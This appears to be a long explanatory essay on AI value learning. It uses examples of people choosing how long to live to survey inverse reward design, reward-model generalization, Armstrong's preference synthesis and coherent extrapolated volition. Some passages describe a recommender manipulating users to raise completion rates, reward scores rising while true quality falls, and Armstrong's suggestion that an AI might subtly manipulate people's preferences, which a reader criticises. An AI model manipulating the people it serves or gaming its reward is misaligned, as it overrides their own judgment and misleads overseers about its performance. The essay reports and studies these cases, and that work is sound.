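|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Yes | 60 | 100 | The gamble |
| 1 − e^(−L/50) | Yes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 60 years |
| L up to 70, then 140 − L | Yes | 60 | −86 | 60 years |

The three functions agree about tomorrow because all of them rise at the start, which is all that a choice about a single day can reveal. Seventy years of daily choices would distinguish the third function from the others, since Tom would start refusing at 90. But if he chooses without error, no number of daily choices can separate the first two, because both favour another day at every age. Offering Tom a choice between 80 and 100 certain years would separate the second from the third, because he would take 100 under the second and 80 under the third.

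A programmer can also decide between the functions by accident. The standard set-up that Rawat and Rust describe includes a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the value of each later period. If every year is worth 1 and the factor is 0.98 a year, even an endless life is worth only 50. This gives almost exactly the second function multiplied by 50, which is bounded like the functions that lead an agent to refuse Omega's trades. A programmer who picked 0.98 for convenience would have ruled out the first function before the system had observed any choices.

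A person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an AI agent's goal, and has seen how well each of its possible actions works, may still be unable to predict its choices in a new environment. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, and two causal models fit all the data equally well. Then the patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, treatment A now works for 20% of patients and treatment B for 80%. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

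People's choices can also depend on what they believe about the world. Ruth would say yes tomorrow whether or not she thought a person of 120 could be vigorous, but that belief might change her answer to the offer of a life-extending treatment. She might also change her mind as she learned what very old age was like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for interpreting imperfect choices assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and develops a method for someone who is still learning.

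### When every choice is known

The right questions would eventually narrow down Tom's utility function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identified a problem that remains even if the system can predict what a person would do in every situation.

They divide a person into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the combined result, her policy π:

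p(R) = π

This is like knowing the product of two numbers without knowing either number. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Unless the system assumes something about the planner, whatever it does for her could be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations of Ruth's behaviour are about as simple as any:

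- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants in each situation is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include many such details.

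Reversing both the goal and the level of skill in a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour gives another explanation that fits equally well. Ruth's behaviour is consistent with her loving life and being fairly good at getting what she wants, but also with her hating life and being just as bad at getting what she wants. These explanations are about the same length, so a value learner can't choose between them by picking the simpler one.

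The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. But the reversed explanation alone is enough to cause trouble, because a system that adopted it would try to give Ruth the opposite of what she wants.

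In their poker example, Alice has a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. Friends could probably tell which goal she had by watching her on other occasions, but they would be using assumptions about people that they hadn't learned from her behaviour alone.

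Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that someone red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. People rarely need to say this, but a computer may need to be told. Some normative assumptions concern how to extend preferences to new situations, and anyone acting for Ruth needs to know these. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand. Armstrong has also proposed a way to assemble a person's values from their partial preferences.

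### Saying 90 and accepting every extension

Suppose Ruth reaches 90, accepts a year of the new treatment, and goes on accepting another year whenever her doctors offer it. All the while she says that 90 years would have been enough. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ruth wants | Why she talks and chooses as she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To go on living | She chose 90 when she expected to be frail, and still repeats it from habit | More treatment |
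| A life of about 90 years | She accepts each year because she is afraid of dying | Help with her fear, and with stopping |
| A life that ends, but not by her own choice | She means what she says and also means each yes | An arrangement that doesn't make her choose her own death |
| To have died long ago | She always picks the option she likes least | No more treatment |

A system that assumed Ruth was good at choosing would arrive at the first explanation, and nothing in the data would show if it was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's real one.

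Nobody would take the fourth explanation seriously, but people could reasonably disagree about the other three. Someone who gives present choices more weight than old forecasts would favour the first, while someone who gives calm statements more weight than frightened choices would favour the second.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general assumption, that people make reasonably good use of limited time and attention. This would rule out the fourth explanation, because someone who always picks the worst option is not using their time and attention well. It would also give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. That seems right, but it may not help much with Ruth. She may have said 90 because it is a round number, and she may accept each extension without much thought. If so, the assumption would give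 little weight to either her original answer or her later choices.

### Whether to give people what they choose

Even if a system correctly inferred people's preferences from their choices, those preferences might not determine what it should do for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects to treating revealed preferences as the goal of AI. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may come to want little, as Amartya Sen observed. Choices also give reliable information only about situations people meet, so a system can learn little from them about rare ones such as emergencies.

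All of these objections apply to decisions about longer life. A man's smoking doesn't show that he wants to die at 65. Someone who would refuse to let her neighbours live to 150 has a preference that a system shouldn't satisfy automatically. A patient who has never been able to afford good care may turn down treatment because she has learned not to expect it. But a system that corrects for any of this has to decide which preferences count, and Gabriel notes that it then no longer relies only on what it observes.

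Gorman and Armstrong simulated what can go wrong when a system pursues people's choices directly. A program recommended videos to 150 imaginary users. Whether they finished a video depended partly on their tastes and partly on their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. A program that had information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A program that always chose the video best suited to their tastes got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. Gorman and Armstrong built this conflict into the simulation, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Still, a care system rewarded for every yes might learn to ask about another week at the moments when Ruth was most frightened.

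Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Gabriel and argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a system that doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to extend a preference to a new option in a way the person would endorse. De Font-Reaulx's flu vaccination example is an easy case because the reason is obvious.

Their criticism also applies to the reward functions that most systems use, which add up a score for each moment. If Ruth thinks a life needs an ending, such a system could represent her view only if its description of each day included enough about her life before that day.

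Utility functions also fail when a person can't rank two options. Ruth may have no preference between 95 years near her family and 130 years spent mostly among strangers. If she still has none after a year is added to the shorter life, she doesn't regard the two as exactly equal either. A utility function assigns each life a number, so it implies a preference or a tie where she has neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages: people judge the options by each of their values separately, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and then decide. This fits Ruth's case better, but the system would still have to find out what her values are, and her choices alone may not reveal them.

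### A stated goal as evidence

Ruth could tell the system what she wants, and a programmer could write it down as a goal, but people write goals with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer was considering.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests it on maps containing only dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that lava exists. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for lava, and a robot that optimizes it literally may drive straight into some.

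In inverse reward design, the robot works out which true goals would have made Alice's reward function a good choice on her test maps. A goal that heavily penalizes lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it or one that rewards it. Her reward function is equally good evidence for all three, so the robot can conclude that it doesn't know what she thinks of lava.

The robot also has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and each step is worth −1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the route around the lava takes 8.

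| Route | Average value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −14 |
| Round the lava | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average drives across, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes round. In their simulations it avoided lava much more often than a robot that took the reward literally, even though Alice had never mentioned lava. It did less well when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because inferring Alice's possible goals from the sorted map instead of the raw observations made it harder for the robot to work out what it didn't know.

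Ruth's "90 would be enough" is like Alice's reward function, since Ruth was probably picturing old age as it is now. It gives the system almost no evidence about whether she would love or hate to be 120 with the body of a 40-year-old. Sorting could cause trouble here too. If the system's records had only the categories "under 65", "65 to 90" and "over 90", it would group a vigorous woman of 120 with frail people before considering what she wanted.

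### Reward models outside their training range

Developers of language models use learned rewards on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Recent tests show how reward models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

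Even small changes to prompts or answers can lower a reward model's accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model that was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Its accuracy fell to 70.29% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the leading reward models on a standard test were all brittle under minor changes, such as rephrasing, that should not have affected which answer was better. Adjusting the training made them more consistent.

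Better training helps in other cases too. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard reward model collapsed on a test of biases because it relied on superficial patterns, while a model trained by the paper's own method was much more robust. But improvements may not transfer well to other areas. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model in three specialist areas and tested it on ordinary chat, where its accuracy rose from 59.43% before the training to 60.98% after. On one creative-writing test, it scored 64.96%, while a model trained by a rival method scored 67.72%.

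These losses are modest, but most of the changes that caused them were also small. A translated question differs much less from the original than Ruth's 900th birthday does from her 60th.

The damage can be greater when a system uses a reward model to search for the best answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how accurately a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how accurately it does so on the answers the trained system later produces. The system moves towards high-scoring answers, which may include some that the preference data barely cover.

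*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows this happening with rewards that score answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions outside the training set, the score from the training criteria and a more trusted score rose together at first. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell, while the score from the training criteria kept rising to 72%, making the system look as if it were still improving. On science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

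Tom's first utility function poses the same danger. It fits his morning choices perfectly, as do the other two, but a system that used it to search for his best possible life would choose the longest one available, where it has no evidence of what he wants. The choice of function hardly matters as long as the system is only deciding whether to help him live until Friday.

### The cost of caution

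A system could avoid these mistakes by never extending a preference beyond the cases it has observed, but it would be almost useless, since every new case differs from the old ones in some way. On Ruth's 61st birthday, the system would have no record of whether she likes breakfast at 61. Google Maps could recommend only roads from its data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

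It also isn't always clear which choice is the cautious one. Suppose a treatment would give Tom 200 further years instead of 70. He would gain 130 units under his first utility function and lose 130 under his third. If the system compares everything with an ordinary life, the worst result of treating him is a loss of 130, so it withholds the treatment. If it compares everything with the longer life, the worst result of not treating him is also a loss of 130, so it treats him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot. Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, and they tried several, including the robot's starting position and the conditions in which Alice had tested it. The test conditions worked best in their experiments, but they attributed this to the new maps being similar to the old ones, whereas a life of 200 years is not very similar to one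 of 70.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be an important part of the solution. The system can choose questions on which its candidate explanations predict different answers. It would learn nothing by asking Tom whether he wants another day, because all three functions predict a yes. Asking him to choose between 80 and 100 certain years would be much more useful, although he would be guessing about a life he hasn't lived. The system could also ask him again later. All three functions favour every day until he is 90, so it has up to seventy years to ask, unless the treatment only works on people who start it young.

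## Armstrong's proposal: assembling values from partial preferences

If a care system asked Ruth enough questions, some of her answers would conflict, and the system would need a way to turn them into a decision. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, proposed a method in 2019 while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last of these really difficult. People have never thought about most situations, so they often have no preference for a system to discover.

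Armstrong proposes to find the small comparisons that a person makes in their own mind and combine them into a utility function for that person at a given time.

### Comparisons in a person's mind

A partial preference is a comparison that someone makes within her own mental model of a situation. Usually the two possibilities differ in one respect, and she imagines everything else staying the same. In Armstrong's example, a person would prefer to take a friend to the cinema. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. Ruth's morning answer is also a partial preference, because she pictures another ordinary day and compares it with dying now, without considering the year 2900.

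Armstrong looks for preferences inside the mind because people can choose badly or misreport what they want. When someone lies about her wishes, her words differ from her mental model, and he takes the model as the truth. His earlier proof doesn't apply to this approach because it concerns only behaviour. But he acknowledges that counting these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption, which no fact about nature requires anyone to make.

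A system can't yet read such models from a brain, so it would mostly have to ask people, and asking can create preferences that weren't there before. Armstrong would therefore use "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that people can answer without a long argument or an unusual state of mind. One example is whether you would have fancied sushi if you had walked past a certain restaurant. He also allows questions about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, but gives the answers less weight, however certain the person feels. If Ruth said she would love to be 900, the system would record her answer but discount it.

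Some wishes depend on false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, Armstrong's system would record that he wants happiness and respect, and steer him away from the date if he is wrong. If Ruth chose 90 because she believed that everyone older was bedridden, the system would record a wish not to be bedridden. This seems right, though the system has to identify the belief behind each wish.

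Concepts can also become hard to apply in new conditions. Armstrong's example is "natural", which people often use to suggest that something is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Those three ideas are easier to apply to an unfamiliar world than "natural" itself. If Ruth said she wanted a natural lifespan, the system would have to work out whether she meant dying without machines, dying before her children, or something else. A treatment that kept her vigorous at 120 might let her die without machines but make her more likely to outlive her children.

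### From comparisons to a utility function

The system next groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to every possible situation. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. The system would make an inference like Nagel's at this stage, because it has to turn thousands of answers about tomorrow into a preference that covers lives of every length.

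Armstrong suggested in his agenda that standard machine learning could already do this, with its usual problems. Wei Dai, whose objection to unbounded utility led to the Lifespan Dilemma, disagreed. He said he valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong conceded that machine learning was not adequate for this, though he saw it as a problem of connecting concepts to the world, which he treats separately in the agenda. But even if a system could identify exactly what Ruth meant by "another day", it would still have to determine whether her wish extends to her 91st year, and the agenda provides no rule for that.

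After extending the preferences, the system weights each one by how strongly the person holds it, then combines them. It adds up preferences about the world. Armstrong thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to be an honourable friend, are more fragile. For these he uses a "smooth minimum", which depends mainly on the least satisfied preference, so that a large gain on one can't easily make up for ruining another.

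People's preferences about their preferences then change the weights. If Ruth wants to be more generous, her generous wishes count for more. A vague preference about preferences need not overrule a strong one, such as love for a particular person. People may also have views on the method itself, such as that simple principles should get extra weight, and the system can adjust its method accordingly. Armstrong admits that many of his starting rules are arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result and hopes that other reasonable rules would also avoid disaster.

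Armstrong has practical reasons for wanting to end up with a utility function. Agents without one can lose value for nothing, as the self-torturer does each time around the money pump, and he expects people who gain more control over their own minds to move towards having one. A utility function is also less likely to drift. These reasons are weaker if, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, some of Ruth's values can't be measured against each other.

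### Ruth's three statements

Suppose the system has three statements from Ruth:

- She prefers another day to death.
- 90 years is enough.
- She wants her views to be consistent.

The first two don't conflict until the system extends them. Suppose it reads the first as a wish for more life at every age, and the second as a wish not to live past 90. Let x be the number of years she lives after 90. Each further year adds less to the first wish than the year before, and counts equally against the second. If M is the weight of her morning wish and L is the weight of her limit, the total is

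10 × M × √x − L × x.

This is highest when x = 25 × (M/L)². If M is 4 and L is 5, the best x is 16, so she should live to 106.

Her third statement is a meta-preference, but it leaves open which of the other two should count for less. One possible rule is to reduce the weaker wish by multiplying its weight by 1 − c, where c is the weight on consistency, from 0 to 1.

| Weight on consistency | Best age if the limit is stronger (M = 4, L = 5) | Best age if the morning wish is stronger (M = 5, L = 4) |
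|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 246 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 3,996 |
| 1 | 90 | No limit |

A small difference in how strongly Ruth holds the two wishes changes the answer by 23 years when consistency has no weight, but decides between 90 years and an endless life when it has full weight. The curves and the rule are invented, but any rule that lets the stronger wish override the weaker one will have this effect. Ruth's desire for consistency would have to be very strong to justify such a large change in the answer.

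Armstrong would be wary of giving it that much weight. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that people can easily make their preferences tidy and consistent by keeping them very simple, and he thinks the risk of losing something valuable outweighs the gain in elegance. But his compromises can be strange too. Ruth never said anything that suggested 106, and she might object to it more than to either 90 or 150. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

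The system could also avoid the conflict by interpreting Ruth's statements differently. Armstrong lets a utility function depend on a person's history as well as her present state, so the function could represent a wish for a life with an ending. The function also describes her at only one time. If the system repeated the procedure when Ruth was 90 and no longer thought 90 was enough, it would get a different function, and it would still need a rule for choosing between the two.

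### When the signs of what people want disagree

Instead of mental models, a system could use what people say, choose, regret or enjoy, or a procedure such as extrapolated volition. Armstrong thinks these roughly agree in ordinary life because, for example, people who regret something usually complain about it and avoid doing it again. He compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Any one instrument, whether it measures temperature, wind, cloud or air pressure, is enough to tell which kind of day it is, but only until the town starts getting rain.

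Suppose Ruth is 300. She accepts every extra year, says that 90 would have been enough, and regrets nothing. The best guess is that a wiser Ruth would want to live to 200. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these measures of her values to follow, because they may no longer be connected with each other or with any more basic measure. If so, there may be no fact about which one is right.

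Dai didn't see why careful people working in ideal conditions would fail to find such a measure if it could be found. Armstrong replied that one can already describe ways they might go wrong, such as social pressure, so whatever they concluded couldn't be the definition of human values. The possibility of error is a good reason to check their conclusions, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether they are right.

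Another reader suggested combining several methods, since each fails in a different way, just as the average of many amateurs' estimates can beat one expert's. Armstrong agreed that this could help but asked what would count as a failure. Averaging cancels errors when there is a true answer and people miss it in different directions. For Ruth at 300, averaging could produce a number that means nothing to her.

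The signs can also agree when something has gone badly wrong. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether anything is wrong with a pleasant ten-minute chat with someone you disagree with. Hardly anyone would object to one, but an AI might be able to rewrite a person's goals in that time. If a system talked Ruth into wanting an endless life, she would choose it, say she wanted it and not regret it.

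### Morally underdefined situations

Armstrong calls a situation morally underdefined when people's existing values don't settle how to judge it. One of his examples is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. Citizens may believe they should resist tyranny but put up with bad elected governments until the next election. This leader's rule has features of both tyranny and bad elected government, and citizens may never have decided how to respond to that combination.

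Armstrong imagines a harder case, in which imperfect copies of people's brains run on computers. This might end death, but the copies might lose their memories over a year, keeping only pictures and videos of what they had forgotten, or their personalities might be subtly different. When Ruth wishes for another day, she assumes that she will be the one who wakes up, so a system can't infer from her wish whether such a copy would satisfy her.

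Armstrong thinks people should avoid going far into such territory, because a large loss seems more likely than a large gain where preferences are poorly defined. In his agenda, he suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slight penalty, which other considerations can outweigh. He objects to change that makes moral categories break down, not to great change in general. Delay would also give people time to notice what they had missed, such as a flaw in the copies.

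For a dying person, though, delaying can be as irreversible as acting. A treatment that keeps Ruth's body healthy for another year leaves her close to situations she understands, so the penalty should be small and the benefit could be large. Copying her brain is a much bigger jump. The system must also choose a baseline. If it compares each year with the one before, each jump will be small, and Ruth could reach 900 without incurring the penalty. If it compares everything with her life at 60, it might refuse a treatment at 150 that she has had ninety years to think about.

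### Listing the ways a concept could extend

Armstrong's later work deals with the step his agenda had left to machine learning. He calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering", and extending those concepts to new conditions "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines value extrapolation as the special case where the concept is a value, a preference or a goal. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he says that some concepts have one obvious extension, while others have several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature can be extended to the quantity defined in physics or to the feeling of being hot or cold.

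Armstrong proposes listing the plausible extensions before choosing between them. He describes a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A system trained on these pictures could be learning about faces or about words. If it then sees a smiling face with the word "sad" on it, it should recognize both possible goals. Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI, a company he co-founded, published a benchmark that tests whether systems can produce both.

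Even simple data allow a huge number of extensions. Armstrong describes images that each show two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could sort the images by any small curve in either zero. New images show which possibilities matter. If they include a zero above a one, the system has to find out whether to classify by the top digit or the bottom one. It can detect that the two features differ in these images without anyone labeling them.

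This could help with Ruth. Every morning so far, she has been alive and has also had her memories, her family nearby and fair health. A system that learned of people who were healthy at 130 but had outlived their friends would have reason to ask her about friendship. She could then say which of these things made her want another day.

If nobody can choose between the extensions, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms. This ranks options in the same order as multiplying the values. Suppose the system doesn't know whether Ruth wants more years or more years near her family:

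| Possible life | Further years | Years near family | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and solitary | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Short and close | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Mixed | 300 | 30 | 330 | 9,000 |

The long, solitary life scores higher if the years are added, and the mixed one scores higher if their logarithms are added. Armstrong calls this method a placeholder, and it doesn't work when two extensions are directly opposed. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. That preference could extend to wanting it high forever, or to wanting it high until some arbitrary date and low afterwards. After that date, no balance satisfies both extensions.

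Armstrong answered that a system should ignore a sudden reversal unless there is evidence for it. That seems right for bank balances. For length of life, the rule resembles Yudkowsky's complaint that making death good above a certain age is a needless special case. A system following it would reject the idea that Ruth's nephew Tom, who has never mentioned a limit, will stop wanting to live when he turns 90. But Ruth has said "90 is enough", which is the kind of evidence Armstrong asks for. The rule also doesn't apply to a wish to live that fades gradually through boredom or loss.

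### What researchers have tested

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tests a related method, which trains several rival predictors on the same data and then uses a few labelled examples from the new setting to choose one. On photographs of celebrities in which two attributes always occurred together, it beat earlier methods in all but one comparison. The paper also gives a number of labels that is enough to find the best of N predictors with probability 1 − δ:

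m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

Here Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best predictor and the second best. For a 95% chance of choosing the better of two predictors, 36 labels are enough if the gap is 50 percentage points, and 877 are enough if it is 10. These numbers are encouraging for photographs, but the most useful labels for choosing between Tom's possible utility functions would come from people who had lived for centuries, and no such people exist.

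There is little evidence for Armstrong's own method. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) reports that an algorithm called ACE distinguished "darkness" from "tankiness" in a recreation of the tank story that Soares retold, but he gives no figures. He also warns that an ordinary image recognizer could pass the test if it had seen enough tanks, without being any better at handling new situations. A fair test therefore has to control what the system has already seen.

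Armstrong now calls the goal "value generalisation" and divides it into three skills. A system should recognize that a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, work out which features bear on the decision, and then decide well, using outside feedback. He plans to set benchmarks for each skill. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) already measures something close to the second skill by testing whether language models generalize people's deep values or their shallow preferences.

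Armstrong ran a small test on the language model Claude, based on the legend that Diogenes mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong retold the story but described the chicken as a small, pale and rather stupid fellow whom someone grabs by the neck. Claude noticed the similarity to the legend but still took the fellow for a human. This is one deliberately misleading prompt, so it shows little about how often models make such mistakes. But a care system could make a similar mistake if it described Ruth at 120 only as "over 90, declines further treatment".

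Armstrong expects research on value generalisation to make AI more capable as well as better aligned, and wants to do it before systems become more powerful. He thinks extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts, because a system whose job is to prevent suffering can't drop the idea of suffering the way scientists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful. He favours a company over an academic project, partly because a company could keep dangerous results secret. An ethics board would own the company's inventions and could block their use, though he admits that the need for profit would put the board under pressure.

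### Bad preferences about preferences

Dai mainly objected that the 2019 agenda could lock in people's mistakes. He argued that many people have terrible meta-preferences (preferences about their preferences), and that Armstrong's system would use these to settle their values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. If some moral theory is true, the outcome could be terrible even though everyone got what their own meta-preferences implied.

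Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences in such cases, and he wanted a way to deal with meta-preferences that are ignorant but confident. Suppose Ruth believes that good people never want more than their parents had. If she has never thought about why, the system could give this belief less weight and rely more on her wish to see her granddaughter grow up. But it would need a standard for deciding which of her principles were ignorant, and Ruth might not accept that standard.

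Dai also asked what the system would do for someone who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Learning that person's meta-preferences seems to require learning how to do philosophy. Armstrong expected the system to produce something that the philosopher would find understandable but a bit ad hoc. That may be adequate for choosing a medical treatment, but it is much less reassuring if the result is permanent. Armstrong concedes that his scheme is hard on people who value continual moral growth.

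People may also reject any account of their values that a machine presents. Armstrong suggested involving them in the process. He also said that, if the result was fairly safe, people might want the AI to manipulate their preferences subtly towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change their minds, and warned that they might rebel if they discovered the manipulation. The reader was right, because Ruth's agreement after such manipulation would be no evidence that the system had understood her. Armstrong's own story of the ten-minute chat shows why.

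### Whether the design is premature

Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, liked the agenda more than most such proposals but thought it specified too many parts by hand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power had beaten systems built from hand-designed features. He compared the agenda to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also distrusted its layers of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

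Steiner also worried that a system rewarded only for accurate prediction might come to describe people in more physical detail than they use themselves, and then extend their wishes differently than they would. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to preserve her body as it is now would accept the same medicine today, but the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would not.

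A commenter replied that people can learn the values of foreigners reasonably well, even though human brains also differ in how they represent things. The commenter thought better machine learning might solve most of the problem, especially if a system found the cases where its candidate generalizations conflicted and asked people about them. Steiner answered that people who agree on everyday cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones, and that he didn't trust their answers about the distant future. Both points apply to Ruth. A system could usefully ask her now whether she would accept an artificial heart, since she can talk to people who have one, but her answer about replacing her whole body would be closer to a guess.

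## Coherent extrapolated volition: what people would want if they knew more

Ruth's answer about replacing her whole body would count for more if she understood the operation and had a year to think it over. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should predict what people would want with this kind of added knowledge and reflection, and act on that instead of on their present wishes. Yudkowsky made this proposal fifteen years before Armstrong set out his method.

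Yudkowsky's simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A friend who gave Fred box A and saw no problem would not be helping him.

The proposal concerns humankind as a whole, but someone acting for Ruth needs a version for one person. The forum post *Alignment* discusses an instruction of this kind to an AI: "Do what I would have wanted you to do". A commenter called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "without the Coherent part".

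### What each clause could change

Ruth says 90 years is enough, while her nephew Tom would always choose another week. Each clause of the proposal could change either answer.

The clause that applies to Fred is *knew more*. Ruth might drop her limit if she learned that the treatment would keep her active. Tom might adopt a limit if he learned that people who live for 300 years forget most of their first century. Nobody knows whether people would forget that much, so in Tom's case the AI would have to predict facts as well as supply them.

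*Thought faster* also covers thinking longer and better. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Given a week, Tom might realize that he had only thought about the next few days and had no opinion about a life without end. Ruth might decide that 90 was just a round number, or she might find a reason behind it, such as wanting her life to have a shape, and hold to it more firmly.

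The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Suppose Tom says yes every week mainly because he is terrified of dying, and wishes he were braver. A braver Tom might still want next week without wanting to go on under all circumstances. Ruth might wish she worried less about being a burden, and without that worry she might ask for more years. The result depends heavily on the ideals people start with. Two women with the same wishes now could end up with very different ones if one admires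 calm acceptance of death and the other admires appetite for life.

*Had grown up farther together* means that the AI should include people's influence on one another when it predicts what they would become, rather than assume that each of them made decisions alone. If Ruth's friends all took the treatment and talked about it for thirty years, 90 might come to seem young to her. Tom might meet people of 150 who had decided to stop and could explain why. The clause treats such changes as growth, but they could equally be adaptation to a new norm. The same ambiguity affects survey answers. Yudkowsky allows for this problem by letting people's volition reject some social influences as not worth including.

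The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* gives people a say in which of their desires and changes count. Ruth might want the AI to ignore whatever she feels at three in the morning. Tom might not want a version of himself with a thousand years of experience to decide anything for him, so the AI would have to stop extrapolating much earlier. A companion clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

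### Modelling a mind instead of extending a trend

Someone asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to treat people's wishes as data and extend the trends. He answered that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would estimate what would happen if a person gained new knowledge or sat and thought for a year, and how her opinions would develop over fifty years.

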